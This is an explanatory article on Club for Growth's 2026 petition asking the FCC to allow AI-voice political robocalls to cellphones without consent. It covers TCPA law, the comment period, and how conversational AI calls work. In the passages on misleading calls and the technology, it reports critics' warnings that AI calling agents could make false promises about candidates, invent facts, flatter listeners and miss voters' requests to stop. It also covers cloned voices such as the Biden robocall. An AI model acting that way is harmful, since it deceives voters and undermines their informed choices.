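# Club for Growth's request to allow AI-voice political robocalls to cellphones without consent

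## Robocalls, consent and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act

Club for Growth, a conservative political group, has asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to let political callers use artificial, prerecorded or AI-generated voices in calls to cellphones without the recipient's consent. Its president, David McIntosh, wants the FCC to treat political speech as it already treats wireless calls about package deliveries and bank accounts, according to Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026). Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, urged the FCC to refuse, warning of "chaos so close to Election Day" if the group could flood phones with calls people never agreed to receive.

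The FCC is the federal agency that regulates communications by telephone, radio, television, satellite and cable. Much of its authority over automated calls comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which became law on 20 December 1991. The Act restricts automatic dialing equipment, artificial and prerecorded voices, and fax advertising. Congress left the detailed rules to the FCC.

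Congress was mainly concerned with telemarketing when it passed the Act. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (1992) summarizes the Act's preamble, which said telemarketing involved more than 30,000 businesses, over 300,000 employees and more than $400 billion a year in commercial activity. But the central prohibition on calls to cellphones applies whether or not the caller is selling something. It covers "any call" made by certain means, including calls asking for votes.

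### The rule for cellphones

The provision at issue is section 227(b)(1)(A)(iii) of the Communications Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. It makes it unlawful to call a cellphone "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice". There are exceptions for emergencies and for calls made with the prior express consent of the person called. (Congress added another in 2015, for calls collecting debts owed to or guaranteed by the government, which the Supreme Court later struck down.)

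The Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers calls that use either an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes a robocall as a call from an autodialer that carries a recorded or artificial voice, which implies that both are required. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September, treats either as enough, using "robocall" to mean any call or text from an autodialer, or any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice. Club for Growth rejects the label for its own calls.

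The statute defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the generator is essential, so software that works through a list of registered voters without one is not an autodialer, however fast it dials. Campaigns can therefore often avoid the rule's autodialer restriction, but not its restriction on artificial or prerecorded voices. Using such a voice is a separate ground for requiring consent, and the FCC stressed in 1992 that the term "autodialer" does not include transmitting one. A campaign worker who dials one cellphone by hand and then plays a recording needs consent for that call. Since a 2024 FCC ruling, the same applies to an AI-generated voice.

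The 1992 order set a fairly low bar for consent. People who knowingly release their phone numbers have in effect given permission for calls to those numbers, unless they instruct otherwise. A number that the caller captured through caller ID without notice to the subscriber does not count. Consent has to be in writing only when the call contains advertising, so spoken consent is enough for a political call. On this reading, a supporter who types a cellphone number into a candidate's volunteer form has probably agreed to hear from that candidate, but a stranger whose number the campaign bought from a data vendor has not. The rule restricts campaigns most in the second case, because these strangers are often the people they most want to reach.

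Recipients can currently withdraw consent at any time and in any reasonable way, such as by telling the caller to stop. The FCC draft would let callers designate one exclusive channel for these requests. For informational robocalls, it would also let callers treat a request as covering only the category of call that prompted it.

### Landlines and the 1992 exemption

Section 227(b)(1)(B) also requires prior express consent for artificial or prerecorded voice calls to residential landlines. Unlike the cellphone rule, it does not restrict live calls made with an autodialer, and it lets the FCC exempt calls "not made for a commercial purpose".

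The FCC quickly used that power. In September 1992, after about 240 parties had commented, it adopted an order exempting noncommercial calls to residences from the consent requirement. Several commenters had objected that calls from nonprofit organizations were as much a nuisance and an invasion of privacy as any others. The FCC replied that commercial calls had produced by far the most complaints, and that nobody had presented evidence that noncommercial calls were as serious a concern. It read the exemption as covering research, market surveys and political polling. The exemption has allowed recorded political calls to landlines without consent ever since, though it rests on the modest evidence gathered in a single proceeding about the calls people were getting at home in the early 1990s.

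For most of that time the exemption did not limit the number of calls. In December 2019 Congress required every such exemption to specify who may call, whom they may call and how often. In response, the FCC capped artificial or prerecorded calls to a residential line at three in any 30 consecutive days, according to insideARM, a trade publication for the debt collection industry. The 2024 election was the first federal election under the new conditions, according to *The FCC Did Not Ban All AI Robocalls*, the Elias Law Group's advice to political organizations. Those conditions also require callers to offer an automated way to opt out and to keep a written do-not-call policy.

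### Why cellphones got stricter treatment

Congress restricted robocalls to cellphones partly because recipients could be charged for them. The 1991 law lists cellphones alongside pagers and "any service for which the called party is charged for the call", and cellphone customers at the time commonly paid by the minute for incoming calls.

In one of its first applications of the rule, the FCC held that a market research firm's calling program was unlawful without consent because customers who answered paid for the connection. The firm, West Marketing Services, rang random cellular numbers to estimate each carrier's share of a local market. Its program called in the middle of the night, let the phone ring twice and hung up if a customer answered, which happened in only about three of every 1,000 calls. In the same order, the FCC allowed cellular carriers to send automated calls to their own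 subscribers without additional consent, provided the subscribers paid nothing for them. Ten years later, the FCC (2002) observed that the number of people who paid to receive calls and messages had grown dramatically with the spread of wireless service.

The cost argument has lost most of its force now that unlimited calling plans are the norm, but the privacy argument still applies. Commenters told the FCC in 1992 that recorded calls were harder to reject or avoid than live ones, and the agency accepted that recorded calls raised separate privacy concerns. Congress tied the FCC's power to exempt some cellphone calls both to the absence of a charge and to the privacy rights the law protects. This power is separate from the FCC's power to exempt landline calls and has different conditions.

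Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 per person, according to the Congressional Research Service. That total includes frauds, pharmacy reminders and school closure notices, so it doesn't measure political calling, but it suggests why people might value a say over who else can call them. Whether a recorded message is more intrusive on a cellphone than on a landline is a matter of judgment, and the 1992 record is not much help because few Americans carried a phone then.

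Meanwhile, the decline of landlines has been shrinking the reach of the landline exemption. By June 2025, wireline services made up less than 17% of the 473 million retail voice connections in the United States, and mobile subscriptions made up the rest, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Voice Telephone Services Report*. That is at most about 80 million wired lines, many of them in offices. Connections do not correspond exactly to voters, because a family may share one landline and one person may carry two cellphones. Still, a group that sends recorded messages only to landlines will miss a large part of the electorate.

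### One message, sent four ways

Suppose a group wants to deliver a thirty-second appeal to vote for its candidate, using the same wording each time. The table is based on the FCC's public guide, *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*.

| How the message goes out | Prior express consent needed? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer dials by hand and speaks, to a landline or a cellphone | No | None of the robocall conditions apply |
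| A recorded or AI voice, to a residential landline | No, for up to three calls in 30 days | The message must identify the caller, and the recipient can opt out |
| A recorded or AI voice, to a cellphone | Yes | The message must identify the caller, and the recipient can revoke consent |
| A text message, to a cellphone | Only if an autodialer sends it | An autodialed sender must stop on request |

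The statute itself requires callers using a recorded or artificial voice to identify themselves. The message must begin by stating who is calling, and a telephone number or address must be given during or after it. These requirements apply even if the recipient has consented or the landline exemption covers the call.

The table includes texts because the FCC has treated them as calls since 2003, a position it repeated in an enforcement advisory on political calling (FCC, 2012). A text has no voice, so whether it needs consent depends on the definition of an autodialer. A message that a person sends manually needs no consent, but how much the person has to do is in dispute. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), which invites comment on Club for Growth's request, also invites comment on a petition from Joe Shields. Shields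 wants the FCC to declare that a texting system is an autodialer if its human operator only clicks "send", thousands of times an hour.

A group can lawfully contact strangers on their cellphones without consent if people speak on the calls or send the texts manually. It cannot use artificial or prerecorded voices for these calls, even though they are the inexpensive way to speak to many people at once.

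### The Do Not Call Registry

Putting a number on the National Do Not Call Registry does not stop political calls. The registry belongs to a separate part of the TCPA, section 227(c), which concerns "telephone solicitations". Congress defined these as calls that encourage people to buy, rent or invest in property, goods or services, which an appeal for votes does not do, and it excluded calls by tax-exempt nonprofit organizations.

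The FCC was slow to set up a do-not-call registry even for sales calls. In 1992 it rejected a national database, citing estimated first-year costs of $20 million to $80 million, and instead required each telemarketer to keep its own list of people who had asked for no more calls. It later announced a national registry run jointly with the Federal Trade Commission (Federal Register, 2003).

The Do Not Call registry and the consent rule operate independently. A campaign volunteer may call someone on the registry, but a campaign needs consent to play a recording to a person's cellphone, whether or not that person has registered. Congress specified that nothing in the solicitation provisions permits a call that the robocall provisions forbid.

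### Who can enforce the consent rule

Recipients can sue to stop the calls and to recover either their actual financial loss or $500 for each violation, whichever is greater. If the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly, the court may award up to three times that amount, which raises the $500 to as much as $1,500. A campaign that made 10,000 recorded calls to cellphones without consent would therefore risk $5 million in damages, or $15 million if a court found the violations willful and tripled the award. This is a strong reason for a political group to ask the FCC for permission beforehand.

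State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents when they see a pattern or practice of unlawful calls, for the same $500 in damages, which courts can likewise triple. They must sue in federal court and notify the FCC, and they must wait if the FCC has already sued the same defendant over the same violations. The TCPA also does not displace stricter state laws that restrict or ban artificial and prerecorded voice messages within the state, so a caller with federal permission might still need to check the rules in each state it calls.

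The FCC itself can impose fines, which the statute calls forfeitures, with up to $10,000 extra for an intentional violation. But it cannot sue to collect them and must refer unpaid fines to the Department of Justice. The Congressional Research Service found that the department actively pursued two of the nine robocall cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, and that neither the FCC nor the department collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023. Collection is difficult partly because the department often cannot find the people who owe the money. An established political organization is less likely to escape payment this way because it has a known address and assets, and any recipient with a record of the call can sue it.

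## What Club for Growth asked for and how the FCC handled it

Club for Growth pushes for tax cuts, deregulation and school privatization, according to Alaska Native News' *‘The Risk Here Is Severe’* (2026). *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the group plans to spend $175 million on the 2026 congressional midterms, a figure from its website. McIntosh, the group's president, has defended the petition in public, and Michael P. Donnelly, its chief operating officer and general counsel, signed it.

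The $175 million covers all of the group's midterm spending, not just phone calls. At $500 a call, the damages for calling 350,000 cellphones once each without consent would equal that amount, and an average congressional district has more than 700,000 residents.

### What the petition would allow

Club for Growth filed the petition on 31 August 2026, nine weeks before the election. The group called it a petition for expedited waiver, but the FCC pointed out that the group was also seeking an exemption. The waiver would lift the consent requirement in the FCC's own rules, while the exemption would lift the matching requirement in the TCPA, which the FCC cannot waive.

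Club for Growth asked the FCC to let "calling parties" in general, not just itself, make noncommercial political calls to cellphones without prior express consent. Its opponents could use the same permission, as could a Democratic Senate campaign, a union's political committee or a group fighting a local ballot measure.

The request covers every kind of artificial or prerecorded voice. A campaign could play strangers an appeal recorded by the candidate, have software read a script in a synthetic voice (a recorded AI message), or use a language model that listens and replies in real time (a conversational AI call). Swenson (2026), in the Associated Press report *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, expected that granting the request could increase both kinds of AI calling. Club for Growth seems to have conversational calls particularly in mind. It told Reuters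 that these calls are not robocalls because a human starts each one and an AI agent then handles an interview.

The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), a case page on the petition, lists the conditions that the group offered to accept:

- A caller may make no more than three calls to the same line in any 30-day period.
- The caller must provide an automated way to opt out.
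- The caller must keep its own do-not-call list.
- The person called must not have to pay for the call.

The ban on charges comes from the statute. Club for Growth took the other conditions from the FCC's existing exemption for recorded noncommercial calls to landlines, so cellphone users would get the same protection landline users have now.

These conditions don't limit what the voice may say or whose voice it may imitate, and they don't require the caller to disclose that the voice is synthetic. The TCPA's separate identification rule would still apply because the petition concerns only consent, so a message in a cloned voice would have to begin by stating who was responsible for the call. That gives some protection against deception by callers who follow the rules, but a caller who wants to deceive people has a reason to leave the identification out.

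The larger change is that voters would have to opt out of these calls, whereas now a voter who does nothing should get none. Under the petition, every political group that has a voter's number could call, and the voter would have to tell each one to stop.

### Club for Growth's reasons

According to The Dispute Index, Club for Growth hopes that AI calling will help it and its committees contact more people before the midterms, including those who speak other languages. It calls the current rules outdated and says they suppress political speech. It also told the FCC that reaching more voters would make polls more accurate, and that the change would align the rules for cellphones with those for landlines.

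The argument about reach is strong as far as it goes. With so few landlines left, the existing exemption leaves out a large part of the electorate. Live callers can still ring anyone, but they cost far more per conversation, so the consent rule weighs most on groups that have a message and little money for staff. (Club for Growth is not one of them.)

The same problem arises with languages. A phone bank needs callers who speak Vietnamese to talk to Vietnamese-speaking voters, and it may not bother to find them in a district with a few hundred such voters. Software that generates speech can switch languages at little extra cost, so some of those voters might hear from campaigns that currently ignore them. It is unclear whether they would welcome a synthetic voice, but a campaign could already test this on people who had consented.

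Polling is perhaps the most interesting of the reasons, because the consent rule hinders pollsters more than fundraisers. A campaign looking for donors can call past supporters, many of whom have given it their numbers. A pollster needs a sample of the whole electorate, and people who have agreed to hear from political groups are unlikely to be typical of it. But calling more people makes a poll more accurate only if those who answer resemble those who don't. If most people hang up on a synthetic voice and only very political or very patient people stay on the line, a pollster could collect many more interviews and still get a worse estimate than a smaller survey with live interviewers would give.

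Treating cellphones like landlines has an intuitive appeal, but that doesn't by itself justify the looser rule. Without consent, the same recorded call is legal to a voter's landline and illegal to the voter's cellphone, and it is hard to see why someone would design the rules that way from scratch. But requiring consent for both would be just as uniform, and someone who thinks recorded calls are intrusive could equally ask the FCC for that.

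### What three calls per caller adds up to

The limit of three calls a month applies to each caller separately, and the petition would open cellphones to all political callers at once. The National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that works on consumer rights, made this its main objection to the conditions. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) explained the center's view that the limit is meaningless because so many campaigns, political action committees and nonprofits could each make calls.

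The arithmetic is simple. The table shows the most calls that one cellphone could lawfully receive if every group used its full allowance.

| Groups calling the same cellphone | Most calls in 30 days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 1 |
| 25 | 75 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 150 | 5 |

The average American got about 13 robocalls of all kinds in April 2026. Five political groups using their full allowance would more than double that for someone they all called. Twenty-five groups would add nearly six times the average.

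Twenty-five is a plausible number for a voter in a closely fought state. The ballot might include races for the Senate, the House, the governorship and the state legislature, and each race can attract two campaigns, two parties and several outside groups. The total could also grow if the FCC treated Club for Growth and each of its affiliated committees as separate callers, each allowed its own three calls.

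But these totals are only upper limits. Campaigns choose whom to call, and few would spend money on three calls to every number they could find. A voter in a safe district might get no calls. The landline exemption already allows the same totals, so 25 groups may together make 75 recorded calls to one landline in 30 days. A count of the recorded political calls that landline users received under that cap in 2024 would be better evidence than either side's predictions of callers' behavior.

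The cap also sets no minimum gap between calls, so a group could make all three calls allowed in a 30-day period on the day before the election. Campaigns have the most reason to call in the last days, when people are deciding whether to vote and for whom.

### Opting out in the last days of a campaign

Club for Growth says that people who do not want the calls could use the automated opt-out. The National Consumer Law Center objects that callers would have up to 10 days to comply with a request to stop.

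If a voter got a first call on Sunday 25 October and opted out immediately, the group could lawfully keep calling until the polls closed on Tuesday 3 November. Rouzer gives the period for stopping only as "10 days", so the deadline would be Wednesday 4 November if those are calendar days, or Friday 6 November if they are business days.

A voter would have had to opt out by 23 October, counting calendar days, or by 19 October, counting business days, to be sure the calls would stop by Election Day. The FCC was still accepting comments on 19 October. According to Swenson, it could have ruled as soon as late October, in which case opting out would have guaranteed almost nobody relief before the vote.

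The delay also means that callers could use up their call limit after a voter opts out. Suppose 25 groups have a voter's number and the voter opts out during the first call from each. That takes 25 separate requests, since each caller keeps its own list. Each group could still make its two remaining calls within the 10 days, so the voter might get all 75 calls anyway.

This is the worst case, because 10 days is a maximum and an automated system can take a number off a list within seconds. A group has little to gain by calling someone who has just opted out, and the cap would limit it to two more calls anyway. A 10-day delay would be a minor nuisance for most of a two-year election cycle and a serious defect only at the end of a campaign, but Club for Growth filed an expedited petition so that it could make the calls at that time. The FCC could fix the problem by requiring callers to honor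 opt-out requests immediately, or within a day, in the weeks before an election.

### The comment period

On 4 September, four days after the filing, the FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau asked for public comment on the request. Its notice, DA 26-940, described what Club for Growth wanted without proposing to grant it or giving a view on its merits. The bureau also sought comment on the Shields texting petition, which had been waiting since 21 May. Club for Growth's shorter wait looks like favoritism, but the bureau may have combined the two requests because they raised questions under the same law.

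Commenters had until 5 October to file and until 19 October, 15 days before the election, to reply to one another. Interested parties could also lobby the commissioners and their staff in private, as long as they filed a memorandum within two business days listing who attended and summarizing their arguments.

The timing was a little awkward for the agency. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026), published on 2 September, described combating illegal robocalls as the commission's "top consumer-protection priority". Two days later, the bureau asked for views on the petition. The two notices don't strictly contradict each other, since a grant would make the political calls legal, but that might not reassure people who keep receiving them.

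Critics had some reason to think the FCC might move quickly. Republicans lead the commission, and Gomez is one of only three active members, so the other two could outvote her. Critics also told the Associated Press that the agency had bypassed its usual procedures before to serve President Trump's political agenda. As an example, the AP cited the unusually early license review that the FCC's Republican chairman, Brendan Carr, had begun for several ABC-owned television stations, which prompted the company to sue. None of this is evidence that Carr favored the petition. A spokesman for Carr declined immediate comment when Reuters asked about it.

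### Unwanted calls

On 5 October, the deadline for first comments, a coalition of public interest groups urged the FCC to refuse the request. The signers included the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Consumer Federation of America, Common Cause and Public Citizen. They called robocalls "a hated form of communication" and predicted that political robocalls from "AI-generated strangers" would enrage many of the 98% of people in the country who have a cellphone.

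If the coalition is right about the anger, campaigns would have a reason to hold back, because a candidate who infuriates voters may lose their votes. Outside groups have less reason to hold back because they do not appear on the ballot. A voter who gets a dozen calls about a Senate race may not remember which organization made them, and may blame the wrong candidate or stop answering the phone. Each group benefits from its own calls, but the irritation they cause hurts all of the groups, which is a fairly standard argument for having a rule.

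The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued on privacy grounds in its reply comment that unwanted political calls to cellphones interrupt people at least as much as other unwanted calls, and that Congress required consent to protect people from such interruptions. It asked the FCC to deny the entire petition, arguing among other things that nobody has a workable definition of a political call.

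McIntosh answers this kind of objection by comparing political robocalls to package and bank calls, which the FCC already accepts. He argues that political messages are important enough to justify the interruption, without disputing that people dislike robocalls. People who agree about how annoying robocalls are could still disagree about whether political messages are that important.

### Misleading calls

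Gomez mainly feared deception and a surge in calls. She told the Associated Press that granting the request would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". She said groups that do not disclose their donors had already used AI in this campaign to attach candidates' likenesses to inflammatory comments. She argued that without the consent rule, similar messages could reach the phone of nearly every voter in the country.

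Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, raised a similar worry on 19 October, the last day for replies. He said campaigns could imitate an opponent's voice to mislead voters, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). In an earlier appeal, he had pointed to the 2024 New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden.

Even if the FCC granted the petition, a fake call from the opposing candidate would remain illegal wherever another law forbids it. State and federal bans on voter intimidation and certain kinds of election deception do not depend on the TCPA. Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont also passed laws in 2026 that require disclosure in certain AI-generated campaign communications.

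Granting the request would, however, make deceptive AI calls harder to punish. Tim Harper, who leads the elections team at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy group, warned that a grant could weaken a major deterrent. At present, someone who gets a deceptive AI call on a cellphone has to prove only that the caller used an artificial voice without consent. This is usually much easier than proving what the caller meant or that a claim about a candidate was false. If political callers no longer needed consent, the recipient would have to show that the caller broke one of the grant's conditions or violated some other law. This seems to be the strongest of the arguments about deception, because it assumes only that a few campaigns would lie and that the threat of damages at $500 a call now discourages some of them.

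Conversational AI calls raise further concerns. Mekela Panditharatne, senior counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, warned that an AI system could make false promises about a candidate or sway voters with incomplete information. The National Consumer Law Center said that chatbots invent facts and tend to flatter the people they talk to, and it feared that such conversations could push people toward extremism. Harper also worried about privacy, since voters might not know how the AI agent was recording or reusing what they told it.

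If a campaign plays one recording to 100,000 people, a journalist or an opponent can obtain it and check it. A language model would have a different conversation with each of them, and nobody else may ever learn of an error in one of those conversations. Even the campaign might not know what its system had said. Human volunteers also go off script and make mistakes, and no law requires consent for their calls. The objection is strongest if AI systems mislead people more often than volunteers do, or at a scale that volunteers could not match.

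### Changing the rules near an election

Gomez also objected to changing the robocall rules "at the 11th hour", saying that people reasonably expect them "to hold steady while they decide how to vote". Schumer agreed, saying that the approaching election was "a reason to preserve safeguards, not suspend them".

Carr had made a similar complaint in July 2024, when the FCC, then under Democratic control, proposed disclosure rules for AI-generated content in political advertisements. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, Carr (2024) objected that the proposal would impose new regulations on political speech "at the eleventh hour" and echoed an initiative of the Democratic National Committee.

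Carr's dissent makes two objections to the 2024 proposal. One is that a regulator was changing the rules of a campaign in its final months, which applies equally to lifting the consent requirement in late October. The other is that the government was adding restrictions on political speech. If that was the problem, Carr could consistently vote for the petition, since it would remove a restriction. Gomez's objection also has a difficulty, because anyone who thinks the agency should never change campaign rules near an election must accept leaving a bad rule in place until the election is over.

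A change in late October would also favor groups that already had the software, phone numbers and scripts ready. Club for Growth had been preparing to use AI calling tools since at least August. A smaller campaign that learned of the change a week before the vote would have little chance to make its own AI calls or respond to those from other groups. If the FCC granted the same permission a year before an election, everyone would have time to prepare.

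The petition would give Democratic and Republican groups the same permission, which makes it hard to support Schumer's description of it as "yet another attempt by Republicans to mislead voters". The National Consumer Law Center, which opposed the petition just as firmly, warned about calls from "political callers of any party". Republican groups might still have been better prepared to use the change in 2026.

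Club for Growth was the only supporter of the petition quoted by Reuters and the Associated Press. That is weak evidence about the comments overall, since anyone could file one and reporters tend to call well-known advocacy groups. Other political organizations that would benefit might also have preferred to let Club for Growth take the criticism. The FCC has to decide whether the law allows the request and whether it would serve the public, so the number of comments on each side does not determine the outcome.

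### No decision before the election

The FCC does not seem to have issued the late-October ruling that critics feared, even though the bureau had taken its first step quickly. EconoTimes reported that by 20 October an FCC spokesperson had told Al Jazeera that no order on the petition was planned and that asking for public comment was routine.

EPIC was still publicizing its opposition on 30 October, four days before the midterm elections, and mentioned no decision. As of early December 2026, apparently no one had reported that the FCC had granted or denied the petition, or that Club for Growth had withdrawn it.

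The FCC had no plans to issue an order, which for the midterms had the same effect as a denial because the consent rule stayed in force. But the FCC did not deny the request, and it could still consider it before a later election, since the bureau's notice describes a request for political calls in general and mentions no end date. It would then have time to consider changes that were hardly practical in October, such as a limit on the total number of calls to one phone or a much shorter deadline for honoring opt-outs.

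## How AI voice calls work and how the law classifies them

A speech synthesizer produces a recorded AI message once, and everyone who answers hears the same audio. A conversational AI call is harder to run because the software has to complete several steps in sequence while the voter is on the line. Club for Growth argues that its conversational calls are not robocalls. But the TCPA's consent rule depends partly on whether the call uses an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the FCC classifies AI-generated voices as artificial.

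### From the phone list to the stored answer

The campaign starts with a list of numbers, often from a voter file or a data vendor, and a person or a program dials them. The caller's phone company vouches for the number on the caller ID by attaching a digital signature to the call. The recipient's phone company uses the signature to help decide whether to connect the call, label it "spam likely" or block it. This system, called STIR/SHAKEN, checks only a call's routing data, so it cannot detect whether the call will use an AI voice, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

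Phone numbers get reassigned, so an AI agent may greet a stranger by the previous owner's name. Since 2021 callers have been able to check the Reassigned Numbers Database, and doing so gives them some legal protection if they accidentally reach someone who never consented. If political callers no longer needed consent, they would have less legal reason to check the database.

When someone answers, speech recognition software converts the voice into text, usually while the person is still talking. It also has to detect when the person has finished. If it responds too early, the agent interrupts, and if it waits too long, the caller hears an awkward silence. Phone audio is poorer than a good microphone recording, and many people answer in a car or with the television on. A small error can reverse an answer, since "I'm not voting for her" sounds a lot like "I'm now voting for her".

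The software then passes the text to a language model, along with the conversation so far and the campaign's instructions, which might include survey questions, the candidate's positions and subjects to avoid. The model composes a reply, which may be false. Saunders and Carter (2024), writing for the National Consumer Law Center and three other groups, warned the FCC in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* that language models can produce credible but false statements, especially when their training data are thin or out of date.

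Local elections are a hard case because a model may have learned little about a county race or this year's polling places. A campaign can put the correct facts in the instructions, but it can't anticipate everything a voter might ask. Saunders and Carter's best-known example is a legal brief in which ChatGPT cited half a dozen fake court cases. ChatGPT then ran on a much weaker model than those available now, so the example shows that such errors happen, but not how often they would happen in a 2026 call.

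Next, a speech synthesizer turns the reply into sound, in an invented voice or one cloned from a real person. The delays from each step add up, and because people usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, a pause of even a second or two feels odd. Developers shorten the pause by starting each step before the previous one has finished. Some systems skip the text and use a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. Faster replies leave less time for other software to check them before the voter hears them.

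Finally, the system stores the answers, sometimes as a recording or a transcript. It can also sort them into categories such as "undecided" or "worried about taxes", which the campaign adds to its voter file. If the software wrongly marks a supporter as an opponent, the campaign may never remind that person to vote. Saunders and Carter noted that debt collectors already used AI to gather data on people's "communication preferences, response times, and engagement patterns". Much the same information would be useful to a campaign.

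### Missed requests to stop

People can sometimes opt out of a recorded message by pressing a key. In a conversation with an AI voice, they say things like "lose my number" or "I already told you people no", and the software has to determine which of these are requests to stop all future calls. It should probably treat "don't bother me with this again" as one, but not "I'm busy".

The FCC's September 2026 draft order cites banks' complaints that systems for recognizing nonstandard opt-out requests are expensive to build. Other companies said they had to process some requests by hand, which caused delays. A good language model should recognize these requests better than older software that listens for a few fixed words. But if it misses one, the voter may think they have opted out and then get another call.

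A request to stop the calls can also get lost after the software recognizes it. Saunders and Carter described patients who asked medical offices to stop repeated recorded reminders. Many offices replied that an outside contractor handled the calls and that they had no way to pass the request on. A campaign that hires a calling company could have the same problem.

FCC rules require an automated opt-out for recorded telemarketing calls and for recorded calls made to landlines under an exemption, but not for political calls to cellphones whose owners have consented. Those owners can still revoke their consent. Saunders and Carter wanted the FCC to extend the requirement to all calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice. Club for Growth's proposed conditions include an automated opt-out, so on this point they are stricter than the current rule for consented calls.

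### What conversation adds for a campaign

A recorded message gives the campaign full control over the wording, but the campaign learns little beyond whether someone answered, how long they listened and which keys they pressed. The recording also can't respond when a voter misunderstands it or asks for it in Spanish. A conversational agent can respond in both cases and ask follow-up questions, which makes it more useful for polling.

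The main attraction of AI calls is probably that they save labor. Ten thousand five-minute interviews take 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours. Twenty callers working eight hours a day would need more than five days for the conversations, not counting time spent dialing people who don't answer. An AI system can hold many of the conversations at once, so a campaign doesn't have to recruit, train or pay 20 people. The campaign still pays for phone time and computing, and each additional cent per minute would add $500 to the bill for those interviews.

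The saving would be much smaller if a person had to stay on every call. In Club for Growth's description, the person only starts the call, so one worker could start a great many.

### Two separate triggers for consent

The Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an autodialer in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had received texts warning that someone had tried to log in to his Facebook account, though he didn't have one. He sued under the TCPA, arguing that Facebook's system was an autodialer because it stored phone numbers and contacted them automatically.

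The parties disagreed over whether the statute's words about a random or sequential number generator applied to both verbs in the phrase "store or produce". Duguid argued that they applied only to "produce", so equipment that merely stored and dialed numbers counted as an autodialer. The Court agreed with Facebook that they applied to both. On Duguid's reading, an ordinary smartphone might have counted as an autodialer, since it stores numbers and can dial them.

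The decision helped political groups considerably, because many campaigns and public interest organizations work from predefined contact lists, as the Institute for Free Speech (2025), which opposes restrictions on political speech, told the FCC. But the decision did not change the restriction on artificial and prerecorded voices.

The table shows how the two triggers apply to noncommercial calls to cellphones, assuming the software that uses a voter list has no random or sequential number generator.

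| How the call works | Autodialer? | Artificial or prerecorded voice? | Consent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer dials by hand and speaks | No | No | No |
| Software dials from a voter list and a volunteer speaks | No | No | No |
| Software generates random numbers and dials them, and an interviewer speaks | Yes | No | Yes |
| A volunteer dials by hand and plays a recording | No | Yes | Yes |
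| A volunteer dials by hand and an AI agent talks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software dials from a voter list and an AI agent talks | No | Yes | Yes |

Putting a human in charge of dialing can therefore remove only one of the two reasons for requiring consent. To remove the other, the campaign would have to show that the AI agent's voice is not artificial.

### The 2024 ruling on AI voices

In February 2024, less than three weeks after a robocall imitating President Biden reached New Hampshire voters, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). It confirmed that the TCPA's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers current AI technologies that generate human voices. All the commissioners, including Carr, who was then in the Republican minority, voted for it.

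The TCPA does not define an artificial voice. The FCC reasoned that AI-generated messages are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". This test doesn't depend on whether the voice fools anyone, so it covers both an obviously robotic voice and a perfect copy of the candidate's voice that the candidate has approved.

The FCC noted that its reading fitted court decisions. It quoted a 2023 federal appeals court opinion, *Trim v. Reward Zone USA*, which described an artificial voice as including a humanlike sound "originated by artificial intelligence". Because that case was about text messages, the remark gives the FCC's reading some support but isn't a holding on AI calls.

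The FCC also acknowledged that not every AI call is deceptive or annoying. It saw this as a reason to let recipients choose which calls to receive, as the consent rule does. No commenter on the issue opposed the agency's conclusion, and 26 state attorneys general had urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial.

The Elias Law Group told political organizations that, under the FCC's ruling, they could still use AI voices to call landlines within the existing limits and cellphones with consent. It suggested collecting opt-ins for this purpose. Some headlines made the ruling sound like a complete ban. The New York Times announced that the FCC "Bans A.I.-Generated Robocalls", and the agency said in its press release that it had made AI voices in robocalls "illegal".

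The TCPA's voice restrictions also apply only to outgoing calls, as the FCC later explained in the Federal Register. If voters call a number that a campaign advertises, an AI agent can answer without their prior consent. A campaign could test conversational AI this way, though most callers would already be interested.

### Whether the ruling covers live conversation

The FCC's ruling focuses mostly on voice cloning, and its examples include the fake Biden call and scams that imitate relatives. Someone might therefore argue that the FCC wasn't thinking of an honest AI interviewer with an invented voice.

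The text of the FCC's ruling goes against that argument. The FCC wrote that the TCPA allows no exception for technologies that "purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent", which fairly describes conversational AI. It applied its reasoning to both wholly synthetic voices and imitations of real people, when callers use them "to interact with consumers". The FCC had also mentioned AI that interacts with people as though it were a live human caller in the inquiry that led to the ruling.

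The TCPA's cellphone provision covers calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, whether or not they deliver a message. The landline provision covers calls that use such a voice "to deliver a message", so a caller might argue that it excludes interviews, which ask questions. That isn't a very natural reading, since a pollster's questions are also something the caller wants to convey.

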